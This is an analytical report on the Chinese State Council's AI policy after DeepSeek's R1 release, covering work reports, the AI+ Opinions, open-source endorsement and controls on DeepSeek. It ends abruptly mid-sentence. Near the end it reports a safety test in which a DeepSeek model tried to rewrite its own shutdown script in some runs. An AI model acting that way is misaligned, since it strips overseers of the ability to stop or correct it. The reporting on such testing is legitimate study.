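# How China's State Council responded to DeepSeek

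## The State Council, DeepSeek and AI policy up to January 2025

The State Council is China's central government, and DeepSeek is a private AI company in the eastern city of Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers). Anyone could download it, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. Over the next two years the State Council endorsed open-source models and issued a national plan for spreading AI through the economy, while government offices across the country began using Chinese models. Some of the policy is older than R1, and the State Council's way of making policy limits the influence of any one company, so the order of events does not by itself show that DeepSeek caused these changes.

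### Who "Beijing" is

Journalists use "Beijing" to mean almost any Chinese authority, including the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping, the State Council, the national legislature and sometimes a provincial government.

The State Council consists of the Premier, the vice-premiers, the state councillors, the ministers and a few other senior officials. Li Qiang has led it as Premier since March 2023. Its 26 ministries and equivalent departments include the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning. The NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI services, are the two agencies that matter most for AI.

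The Party stands above the State Council. In March 2024 the legislature revised the State Council Organic Law, which governs the central government, and Article 3 now obliges the State Council to uphold the Party's leadership and carry out its decisions. Changhao (2024), in *NPC 2024*, an annotated translation of the law, considers the clause more symbolic than practical, since the Party already dominated the relationship. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to get deeper control over State Council*, a Peking University researcher said that Xi leads the Party in deciding the overall direction and that Li's State Council is his "loyal policy implementer". A new line in a State Council document is therefore better evidence of what the government intends to do than of who wanted it.

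The State Council formally answers to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Deputies there passed the revised Organic Law by 2,883 votes to 8, which suggests that a Premier can expect little resistance from them.

Local governments work under the State Council's leadership but make their own plans and spend their own money. Headlines can easily obscure this difference. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites reports that provincial officials in Zhejiang, whose capital is Hangzhou, now screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's management.

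### How a Government Work Report comes about

Each March the Premier delivers a Government Work Report to the legislature, reviewing the past year and setting tasks for the next. The State Council's Research Office writes much of it. Ning Jizhe, the office's director in 2015, told the government's website, gov.cn (2015), that work started in earnest in August and that the drafters went through forty to fifty versions. According to another gov.cn (2015) account from the same week, work started in September and Xi hosted two meetings of senior Party leaders to discuss the content.

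The Premier seeks outsiders' comments on the draft government work report late in the process, at symposiums he chairs around January. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended one on 20 January 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. The drafters also send the text round the government. For the 2024 report, they handed out more than 4,000 copies and received over 1,100 suggestions for revision, according to Xinhua's *Chief drafter expounds on gov't work report* (2024); an online campaign brought in another 1.6 million suggestions from the public. A plenary meeting of the State Council then discusses the draft. Xinhua's *China's State Council discusses draft government work report* (2024) dates that year's meeting to 18 February. The Premier delivers the report to the legislature in early March, the drafters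 make final changes in response to the deputies, and the legislature adopts it.

By the time a guest speaks in January, the draft is about five months old, and his remarks are added to more than a thousand other proposals. He may still change a line, but a phrase in the March report that suits his company is, by itself, poor evidence that he put it there.

Officials care about the exact wording of the Government Work Report because the State Council turns it into assignments every year. At an executive meeting in March 2021, the smaller and more frequent gathering of the Premier and his deputies, it assigned 44 key tasks from that year's report to named central bodies or local authorities, each with a time frame, gov.cn reported. Trivium China's *State Council approves Government Work Report task list* (2025) describes the list as an implementation guide with a deadline for every task. Xinhua's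 *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the 2026 list was approved eight days after the Premier's speech.

Provinces also respond to the wording, often before they receive specific instructions. The AI+ initiative is the policy of spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. The Carnegie Endowment calls it "a policy meme", meaning a slogan that shows what the leadership wants and makes it easier for others to find resources for it. Liaoning, a north-eastern province with a large heavy-industry base, responded with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

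### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund, which trades using mathematical algorithms, in 2015, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile published by Fidelity. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, he said the fund had created a separate company for large AI models because they had no direct connection with finance.

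High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a second Waves interview from July 2024, says the company had no outside investors and no plans to look for any. It could use the fund's 10,000 A100 chips, which are processors made by the American firm Nvidia and used to train AI. Liang told the interviewer that the company's problem was the American bans on shipping advanced chips to China, and that money had never been a problem.

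Inside China, DeepSeek was already well known for its low prices. In May 2024 it released its V2 model at about one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure and bill text). ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. Liang said he was surprised and attributed the low price to low costs.

He was also giving the models away, and he explained why most fully in the July 2024 interview. He argued that secrecy protects a technical lead only for a while, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned by doing the work. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and doing so earned it respect among engineers, which helped it attract them. He also wanted other firms to build products on DeepSeek's models so that it could focus on research. When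 the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, he answered, "We will not change to closed source."

These reasons are mostly commercial and technical, but partly patriotic. Liang said that China should stop free-riding on other countries' inventions, and Fortune (2025) highlighted his complaint that China's technology industry had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation. How political he sounds depends partly on the translator. ChinaTalk has him say that openness gives a company "a cultural attraction", while the Reuters profile on Fidelity has "soft power".

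### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024 and built R1 on top of it. On 20 January 2025 it announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and 97.3% of those in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions, according to *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models*. OpenAI's o1 also cost about 27 times as much to use. VentureBeat listed its prices per million tokens as $15 for input and $60 for output, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1.

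DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also allowed users to distil R1, which means training smaller models on its answers. DeepSeek released six distilled models of its own alongside R1 and said the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

About a week after Liang met the Premier, investors around the world sold technology shares. The Reuters profile on Fidelity attributed the selloff to DeepSeek's free AI assistant, which the company said used less data than rival services at a fraction of the cost.

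### What open weights offer a government office

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions to the developer's servers, which return answers. A tax bureau or court that uses such a service has to send its files to an outside company.

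With an open-weight model, the office can copy the weights onto its own servers, which is known as local deployment, and keep its files in the building. The office can adapt the model to its own documents, and the developer cannot alter or withdraw the copy. Chinese policy texts usually call such models "open-source", as does DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, a translation of the R1 press release, describes the company as "open-sourcing the model weights". "Open-weight" is the narrower term and does not imply that the training data is also available.

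The Carnegie Endowment also argues that no province could sensibly train a leading model of its own, but that with a good free one it can build specialised applications for a fraction of the cost. The office still needs chips and people who can run them. The distilled models ease that problem because they fit on cheaper machines, but they are less capable. An office that announces it has installed "DeepSeek" may mean R1 or one of these smaller models.

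Local deployment also makes it hard to count how many government offices run DeepSeek's models. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis of the company's business, points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when an organisation runs an MIT-licensed model on its own premises. The company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to government use, and a count has to rely on the offices' own announcements and purchasing records.

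### AI policy before R1

Long before DeepSeek existed, a 2017 national plan set the goal of China leading the world in AI by 2030, and ministries, provinces and investors funded the effort. The Carnegie Endowment describes 2020 to 2022 as a crackdown, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes while other regulators investigated and fined the big technology companies.

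After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The CAC's first draft of a regulation for generative AI, in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which nobody could do. Scholars objected in public, and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 were less strict, and the second agency to sign them, after the CAC, was the NDRC, which is responsible for promoting economic growth. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

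Carnegie sees a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, R1 should have brought more control as well as more enthusiasm, though Carnegie expects the weak economy to complicate the pattern.

The AI+ initiative belongs to the looser period, and its date matters for any claim about DeepSeek's influence. The Government Work Report of 5 March 2024 contains a commitment to "launch an AI Plus initiative", according to the full text in Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024). Xinhua also published a one-line notice that morning, *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024), and Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025) gives the same origin. Carnegie dates the announcement nine months too late, to the Central Economic Work Conference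 of December 2024, the meeting at which the leadership sets economic priorities.

The commitment is part of one sentence in a passage on the digital economy, between mentions of big data and industrial clusters. The sentence sets no target and does not mention open-source models. It predates R1 by ten months, so R1 cannot have prompted the initiative, but it could have affected how quickly the State Council turned the slogan into detailed policy and what that policy contained.

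### Timeline from March 2024

- 5 March 2024: Li Qiang announces the AI+ initiative in the Government Work Report.
- 11 March 2024: The legislature adopts the report and revises the State Council Organic Law.
- May 2024: DeepSeek releases V2 and sets off a price war among Chinese developers.
- July 2024: Waves publishes the interview in which Liang rules out closed models.
- Late December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3.
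- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- 20 January 2025: Liang attends Li Qiang's consultation symposium.
- Late January 2025: Investors sell technology shares worldwide.
- 5 March 2025: The new Government Work Report adds support for "the extensive application of large-scale AI models", in the English version in China Daily's *每日一词* (2025).
- 12 March 2025: A State Council executive meeting approves the year's task list.
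- Mid-March 2025: Regulators adopt rules on labelling AI-generated content, with effect from September.
- April 2025: Xi warns a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, of unprecedented risks from AI.
- 31 July 2025: A State Council meeting approves the guideline on AI+.
- August 2025: The State Council issues the guideline as Document No. 11, the AI+ Opinions, which CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) translates.
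- 6 February 2026: A plenary meeting discusses the next work report and the five-year plan for 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council discusses draft gov't work report, 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).
- 5 March 2026: The Premier delivers that report, Li (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Government*.
- 13 March 2026: An executive meeting divides up the year's key work.
- Late July 2026: Minutes of a long meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors leak; OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the talk to 20 May.

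## What the records of meetings with AI founders show

### The symposium of 20 January 2025

Li Qiang chaired the symposium on the afternoon of 20 January 2025 to hear opinions on the draft Government Work Report. Most public information about it comes from the readout, the official summary that state media published. The English version, in CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), names none of the guests. The Chinese version, which Geopolitechs translated from the state broadcaster CCTV, lists nine speakers, with Liang Wenfeng fourth. He was the only speaker from a company that develops large language models.

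The readout covers all nine speeches in a few lines. The speakers agreed that the past year's achievements were hard-won, and they made suggestions about current problems and the government's work in 2025. The readout does not specify what Liang said.

Li's remarks take up more space and are mostly about the economy. He said that China faced many difficulties, especially growing uncertainty abroad, but that its strengths in institutions, markets, industry and talent were intact. He called for a more proactive fiscal policy, a moderately loose monetary policy, deeper reform and better living standards. He also called for science and technology to move the economy from old sources of growth to new ones, which was the closest he came to Liang's field. He does not mention DeepSeek, AI or open-source models in either version.

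Liang may have argued for open models at the meeting, as he had in his interview with Waves six months earlier. No public record shows whether he did or how Li responded, so any claim that he persuaded the Premier to back open source is guesswork.

### Reasons for inviting Liang

DeepSeek released R1 at around noon that day, according to Geopolitechs, and Liang then left for the symposium. The worldwide selloff of technology shares came about a week later. Officials must therefore have chosen him before R1 was public, so R1 cannot explain the invitation unless DeepSeek had told them about the model in advance, and there is no evidence that it did.

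DeepSeek's founder was most likely invited because of V3, which was about a month old, and the reputation the company had gained from the price war of May 2024. This is an inference, since the readout gives no reason for inviting any of the nine.

Journalists nevertheless saw the invitation as a signal. ChinaTalk called it "political recognition" of DeepSeek's critical place in Chinese AI and noted that Liang had been invited ahead of the heads of China's biggest technology companies. The Reuters profile on Fidelity also treated it as significant that he had been asked for his opinions on policy, and contrasted his youthful appearance with that of the grey-haired academics, officials and state-company bosses around him.

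Liang's attendance may not mean much, because Premier Li holds these consultations every year. He met the non-Communist parties and the national business federation about the same draft the next day, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report* (2025), and gov.cn has an account of the equivalent meeting in January 2024. ChinaTalk pointed out that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, attended the 2024 symposium for experts and entrepreneurs. Baidu also develops AI models, so a leading figure in Chinese AI attended a year before Liang did.

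Officials also seem to fill the guest lists by field. The table compares Liang's symposium with the next one, on 19 January 2026. The guests' posts for 2025 come from ChinaTalk, which differs from Geopolitechs on a few of them. Those for 2026 come from *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Zhang Yushuo's report for the business outlet Yicai.

| Field | January 2025 | January 2026 |
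|---|---|---|
| AI models | Founder of DeepSeek | Chief executive of MiniMax |
| Economics and finance | Economics dean at Peking University; senior executive of the state-owned bank ICBC | Chief economist of Citic Securities; finance vice-dean at Nankai University |
| Other technology and industry | Chairman of AUBO Robotics; robotics specialist from the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Chairman of State Grid; head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
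| Universities | Party secretary of Zhejiang University | President of Peking University |
| Medicine | Deputy director of a Beijing hospital | Director of a Beijing hospital |
| Culture | Specialist in ancient books | Choreographer |
| Sport | Champion gymnast | Badminton world champion |

In both years the attendees included one university leader, one hospital leader, one person from the arts and one athlete. Liang's presence shows that senior officials had noticed DeepSeek, which had kept a low profile, and thought its founder a suitable person to speak for his field. It is not evidence that their views had changed, just as the gymnast's presence is not evidence that the State Council was about to change its sports policy.

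### Later meetings

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping held a symposium with private entrepreneurs. He called for the "healthy and high-quality development" of the private sector, according to a China Daily commentary, *Symposium injects confidence in private sector* (Li Jianglong, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment counts the symposium among the high-level Party meetings to which the leadership invited AI pioneers after R1's release. R1 was already four weeks old and famous, so the organisers could take it into account when they chose the guests. But this was a Party event about private business in general, so it is better evidence of Xi's attitude to entrepreneurs than of the State Council's plans for AI.

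Li held another symposium with economists and entrepreneurs on 9 April 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting with economic experts, entrepreneurs* (2025) says the meeting was about the economic situation and the work ahead, and mentions difficulties caused by changes abroad.

The AI founder at the January 2026 symposium was Yan Junjie. His company, MiniMax, started in early 2022 and had just listed in Hong Kong, where investors valued it at nearly HK$120 billion (about US$15 billion). Zhang Yushuo calls him only the second representative of an AI company to attend the Premier's symposium, after Liang. That count is correct if "AI company" means a firm founded to build AI models, but it leaves out Baidu's Robin Li and so makes the State Council's interest look newer than it was.

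The January 2026 meeting also dealt with the five-year plan for 2026–2030. Xinhua's readout, *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026), is about as general as the one from the year before. Li again called, in the same words, for a more proactive fiscal policy and a moderately loose monetary policy, and he called for stronger "innovation-driven growth". Like the 2025 readout, this one does not mention AI, although the State Council had issued its AI+ Opinions only five months earlier. These summaries can leave out AI even when it is established policy, so its absence from the 2025 readout does not show that Li was indifferent to Liang's subject.

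### Limits on DeepSeek's staff and investors

ChinaTalk warned in January 2025 that "national champion" status could bring DeepSeek investment and government contracts, but also scrutiny and perhaps a "golden share", a small state holding that carries special rights over a company.

Reports of restrictions appeared within about two months. *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, published by the technology publication The Information, cited three people who said DeepSeek executives had forbidden some researchers to travel abroad freely. Two other people said Zhejiang officials were screening investors. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* added that staff had to hand in their passports, and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule.

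The Carnegie Endowment describes the travel limits and investor screening as the government's "intensified oversight" of DeepSeek, and adds that provincial officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. This description goes somewhat further than the original report, in which DeepSeek's own executives imposed the travel limits. The fact that a province screened investors also does not show that the State Council ordered the screening.

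In 2026 the central government's role became clearer. In May, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarised a Bloomberg report that top engineers at firms besides DeepSeek were handing their passports to their employers because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Employers sometimes presented this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by late September some AI and chip executives needed official approval even for short foreign trips by their spouses and children. Bloomberg also said that the restriction was not a complete ban and that it was unclear how many families it affected.

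In July 2026 the State Council published new rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken the rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called the restrictions sweeping. They apply to all citizens and so are not aimed at DeepSeek, but they are a published act of the central government, whereas the passport reports depend on unnamed sources.

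A week later, news broke that the CAC, the internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek. The American AI company Anthropic had published a report on 10 September alleging that seven Chinese developers were passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. The report attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, and over 151 million over three months to Alibaba. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven companies but concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the regulator was concerned that sensitive data from Chinese users might have reached an American firm. The CAC had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

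### Confidence, control and the economy

The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle of looser and tighter control that may explain this tightening. Until 2025, the leaders' technological confidence and the economy rose and fell together. In 2021, for example, the economy grew by 8.4%, many in the Party believed that China had caught up in AI, and regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The two stopped moving together after R1, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy did not. Carnegie expected confidence to push leaders towards tighter control and the weak economy to discourage it, but did not claim to know which would have more influence.

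Control increased in 2026, as the confidence half of the thesis implies. The 2026 measures are mainly meant to stop people, technology and data from leaving China, whereas the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 targeted the market power of the big platforms and what their algorithms showed people. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarised the same Bloomberg report on families, says officials became more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion. The Chinese government made Meta undo the purchase and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology.

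That looks like fear of losing an advantage at least as much as confidence in having one. The two are hard to separate, since a government has little reason to guard technology it thinks is second-rate. Carnegie acknowledged that rising geopolitical tension could also shift the balance towards security. Still, rivalry with the United States explains the choice of measures better than the confidence cycle does.

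The other half of the thesis, that a weak economy restrains control, is harder to test. DeepSeek's fundraising is the most relevant case. Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to seek outside money, and in early 2025 Zhejiang was reportedly vetting potential investors. In June 2026 the company closed its first outside round, worth over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang invested enough of his own money to keep control of the company, and that the largest backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

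A larger round followed in the autumn. DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, or $15 billion, according to reports collected in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). On 22 October the company was still finalising the terms. Estimates earlier that month had started at $12 billion, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). Liang told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate a few months before.

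When Carnegie was writing, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half from a year earlier, and state-owned companies and local governments had taken the lead with projects to adopt DeepSeek's models. By October 2026 DeepSeek could raise very large sums from private Chinese companies, and officials evidently did not prevent it. The funding reports do not show whether officials held back because the economy needed the investment, as the thesis would predict, or had no objection in the first place, as long as the main backers were Chinese.

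### The response to the American ban

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order from late July that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products. The agencies must also remove any they already have, along with other firms' products built using DeepSeek. According to ChinaTechNews' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), the department said it was concerned that the company's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data.

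China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry, both part of the State Council, objected the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the ban discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm, but it announced no retaliation and asked Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue. The timing may explain this restraint. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, notes that the two governments had recently made some progress on AI governance.

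In the Chinese text of the ministry's statement, the journalist's question names DeepSeek, but the answer refers only to "Chinese AI companies". The ministry said these companies had always provided safe and reliable services and obeyed the law wherever they operated. Four weeks earlier, the CAC had reportedly been questioning DeepSeek's staff about what had happened to their users' data. The ministry was willing to defend the company abroad while another regulator investigated it at home.

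## What State Council documents say about AI+ and open-source models

The State Council's policy texts are better evidence of what Li Qiang and his ministers thought of open-source models than the summaries of his meetings, which do not include their views on the subject. The table compares the Government Work Reports of March 2024, 2025 and 2026 with the AI+ Opinions of August 2025.

| Text | On AI+ | On open source |
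|---|---|---|
| Government Work Report, March 2024 | "launch an AI Plus initiative" | No mention in the sentence on AI+ |
| Government Work Report, March 2025 | "support the extensive application of large-scale AI models" | No mention anywhere in the report |
| AI+ Opinions, August 2025 | "broad and deep integration of AI" | "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem" |
| Government Work Report, March 2026 | "advance and expand the AI Plus Initiative" | "build a vibrant open-source ecosystem" |

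### When open source entered AI+ policy

Li delivered the 2025 report six weeks after R1's release, when the model was already famous, but he did not mention R1 or DeepSeek. The Chinese text does not contain the word for open source, 开源 (*kaiyuan*), either. In the passage on AI+, Li promised to combine digital technology with China's manufacturing strength and large market, support the wide use of large models, and develop AI-equipped cars, phones, computers and robots.

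The line about large models is new compared with 2024. It could be a late response to R1, but the drafters could just as easily have written it before R1 came out, since Chinese companies were already registering large numbers of generative AI services in 2024. The omission of open source is just as hard to interpret. Li was already consulting outsiders on a draft the day DeepSeek released R1, so the drafters may not have had time to agree on a position.

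Open source therefore entered AI+ policy between March and August 2025. In March 2026, reviewing the previous year, Li told the legislature that Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem". The claim ends a long list of achievements, all in one sentence, that includes a space probe, a hydropower project and a new aircraft carrier. Among the tasks for 2026, he promised support for open-source AI communities. He did not name a company in either passage, and the praise could apply to Alibaba's Qwen models as much as to DeepSeek's.

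*China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, focuses more on the phrase "smart economy". It notes that Li's report was the first to call for new forms of "smart economy", and describes this as a step beyond AI+. The promise about open-source communities comes under that heading, along with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and very large computing clusters.

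### The AI+ Opinions

A State Council meeting approved the Opinions on 31 July 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *China Approves “AI +” Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025) that officials at the meeting called for the large-scale commercial use of AI and told government departments and state-owned companies to set an example. They also wanted an open-source ecosystem to support the industry.

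The State Council dated the final text 21 August and published it five days later. It addressed the document to all provincial governments and all its own ministries, and set out work in six fields, which CSET translates as follows:

- Science and technology: AI models and shared datasets for research, and faster development of new products.
- Industry: AI in design, production and services, and on farms, for example in plant breeding and drones.
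- Consumption: AI assistants and smart products for the home, the road and the pocket.
- People's livelihoods: AI in workplaces, schools, health care and care of the elderly, with training for people who need new jobs.
- Governance: AI in city management, government paperwork, public safety and environmental monitoring.
- Global cooperation: accessible, open-source AI technology, help for developing countries, and support for the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance.

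The best-known part of the Opinions sets two targets for new-generation smart devices and AI agents, a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define either rate. Either could be a share of people, households, companies or devices on sale. The smart devices listed in the document include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables, so ordinary consumer purchases could account for much of the progress toward the targets. China could meet both targets without anyone using an open-source model, or even a Chinese one.

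Open source has a section to itself, number 11, among eight on the support that AI+ needs. The others deal with models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, talent, law and funding, and security. In section 11 the State Council asks ministries and provinces to:

- support open-source AI communities and bring models, tools and datasets together in them;
- set up ways of evaluating and rewarding contributions to open-source projects;
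- encourage universities to count such contributions towards students' course credits and in assessing the achievements of staff;
- help companies, universities and research institutes find new ways of using open-source technology;
- develop open-source projects and tools with international influence.

Section 11 contains instructions to encourage and support, but it does not oblige any company to publish a model, and it has no budget, deadline or responsible agency. Its most specific item is the academic credit. Liang Wenfeng had counted the respect of other engineers as a reward for publishing, and the State Council wanted universities to add this credit as a formal reward.

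The State Council also left "open source" undefined, although the term has a strict definition that many open-weight models do not meet. A policy brief on DeepSeek, dated 1 April 2025 and hosted on a Commerce Ministry website, cites the October 2024 standard from the Open Source Initiative, an international standards body for open-source software. That standard requires developers to publish their complete code and the model's weights, and to disclose where the training data came from and how they processed it. The State Council's looser usage lets it claim open-weight models as open-source successes without asking developers about their data.

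In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment called AI+ a "policy meme", partly because it had no plan of action and did not divide responsibilities among ministries. The Opinions, issued a month later, addressed some of this criticism by setting out a plan with dates and making the NDRC responsible for coordinating it. But the State Council did not name or assign tasks to any other ministry. It also told regions and departments to adapt the work to their own conditions, which left local governments with most of the freedom that had made the slogan so useful to them.

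### Whether DeepSeek caused the change

The order of events suggests that DeepSeek influenced the State Council's position on open source. Li did not mention open source in his March 2025 report, which officials had begun drafting before R1's release. Five months later, open source had its own section in the State Council's first major AI plan since the release. In between, specialists urged officials to learn from DeepSeek.

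In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu Yanjun (2025), of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that DeepSeek had trained and run models cheaply, which weakened the hold of those who control the most powerful chips. It had also opened its whole range of models, which let organisations in every industry install them as they needed. The State Council included both ideas in the Opinions, calling for more efficient ways of training and running models (section 7) and for open source (section 11).

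The brief on the Commerce Ministry's website is more explicit. Its title recommends using open source to make AI more widely and equally available, and the text calls for faster planning to take advantage of the open-source trend, from technical improvement to wider application. The State Council later asked for "inclusive and efficient" ways of using open-source technology, which sounds similar. But "inclusive" is a very common word in Chinese policy, and American chip controls had given officials a reason to want efficient models long before R1. Wu and the brief show that the argument was circulating among people who advise the government, but not that the State Council adopted it from them.

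Chen Changsheng, a deputy director of the State Council Research Office, was much closer to the drafting, as deputy head of the group that wrote the 2025 government work report. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* summarises his explanation, in March 2025, of the report's passage on AI+. Chen said that investors around the world were reassessing Chinese assets, partly because of AI. So soon after R1, he was probably thinking of DeepSeek, but China Policy does not report him as mentioning the company or open-source models. It mentions DeepSeek in its own introduction, along with the dancing robots at that year's Spring Festival gala. Chen's remark suggests that the drafters had noticed how foreigners now saw Chinese AI, but it doesn't explain why open source came into the policy later.

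China would very likely have made a plan to spread AI through its economy even without DeepSeek. AI+ began ten months before DeepSeek released R1, and the Carnegie Endowment describes it as a spin-off of Internet+, an earlier campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries.

Official support for open source dates back to at least 2017, when the national AI plan included it among its basic principles. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 also backed open-source communities in digital technology. Openness was part of China's diplomacy before R1 as well. Chen linked the AI+ passage to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023, and the Opinions' paragraph on helping developing countries continues that effort.

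DeepSeek was not the only Chinese developer of open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how open-weight models became central as Chinese laboratories hurried to respond to ChatGPT. Many of these laboratories at first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. By the end of 2024, according to Carnegie, Alibaba and Tencent were developing increasingly sophisticated open-source models. An official who wanted to promote open source in the summer of 2025 could cite several Chinese successes.

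DeepSeek probably helped to turn open source from a general principle into a separate part of AI policy with its own measures. R1 was the most famous demonstration that a Chinese company could give away a leading model and gain from it, and advisers were citing it within weeks. The published texts cannot show how much of the change was due to DeepSeek rather than the other developers, because the State Council named none of them.

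### How firm the endorsement is

The State Council continued its support for open source in the draft five-year plan for 2026–2030, which it submitted to the legislature in March 2026. According to Xinhua's summary, the draft calls for faster work on an open-source technology ecosystem and community "with global reach". This is close to the last sentence of section 11 of the Opinions, so the planners seem to have kept the earlier commitment largely unchanged. In his speech, Li listed many of the plan's numerical goals, such as raising the core digital industries to 12.5% of GDP, but none for open source.

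Officials do use numbers to describe its success. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of the industry ministry, spoke about AI+ at a State Council Information Office briefing on 20 July 2026. CRI's *中 인공지능 오픈소스 대형모델, 전 세계서 100억 회 이상 다운로드* (2026), a Korean-language report by China's international broadcaster, says Chinese open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. That exceeds the world's population, so it must include many repeat and automated downloads, and it doesn't show how many people use the models. It does suggest that officials now regard foreign use of Chinese models as a national achievement, which would make it awkward for them to turn against open release.

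The documents support open models more than local deployment, which is the main attraction of open weights for many organisations. In his explanation of the 2025 report, Chen warned that excessive "private deployments" would fragment the market. He probably meant organisations each installing and running their own model. The Opinions similarly encouraged standardised cloud computing and "Model as a Service", in which customers use a model on the provider's servers. Li promised support for public cloud services again in 2026. The two policies are compatible because a company can offer an open-weight model through the cloud, but customers who use it that way give up some of the control that open weights make possible.

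The endorsement also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models, and DeepSeek has now set conditions for doing so. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of what Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes as an internal policy on the most serious risks from AI. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights, but it will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that approving a model for online use will not automatically make it available for download.

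DeepSeek runs some of its safety filters on its own servers, and these do not come with the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company will turn off those filters when it tests models it plans to open. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. About a week earlier, according to ChinaTechNews, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

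How strict the approval is depends on how the new model compares with existing ones in each area of risk:

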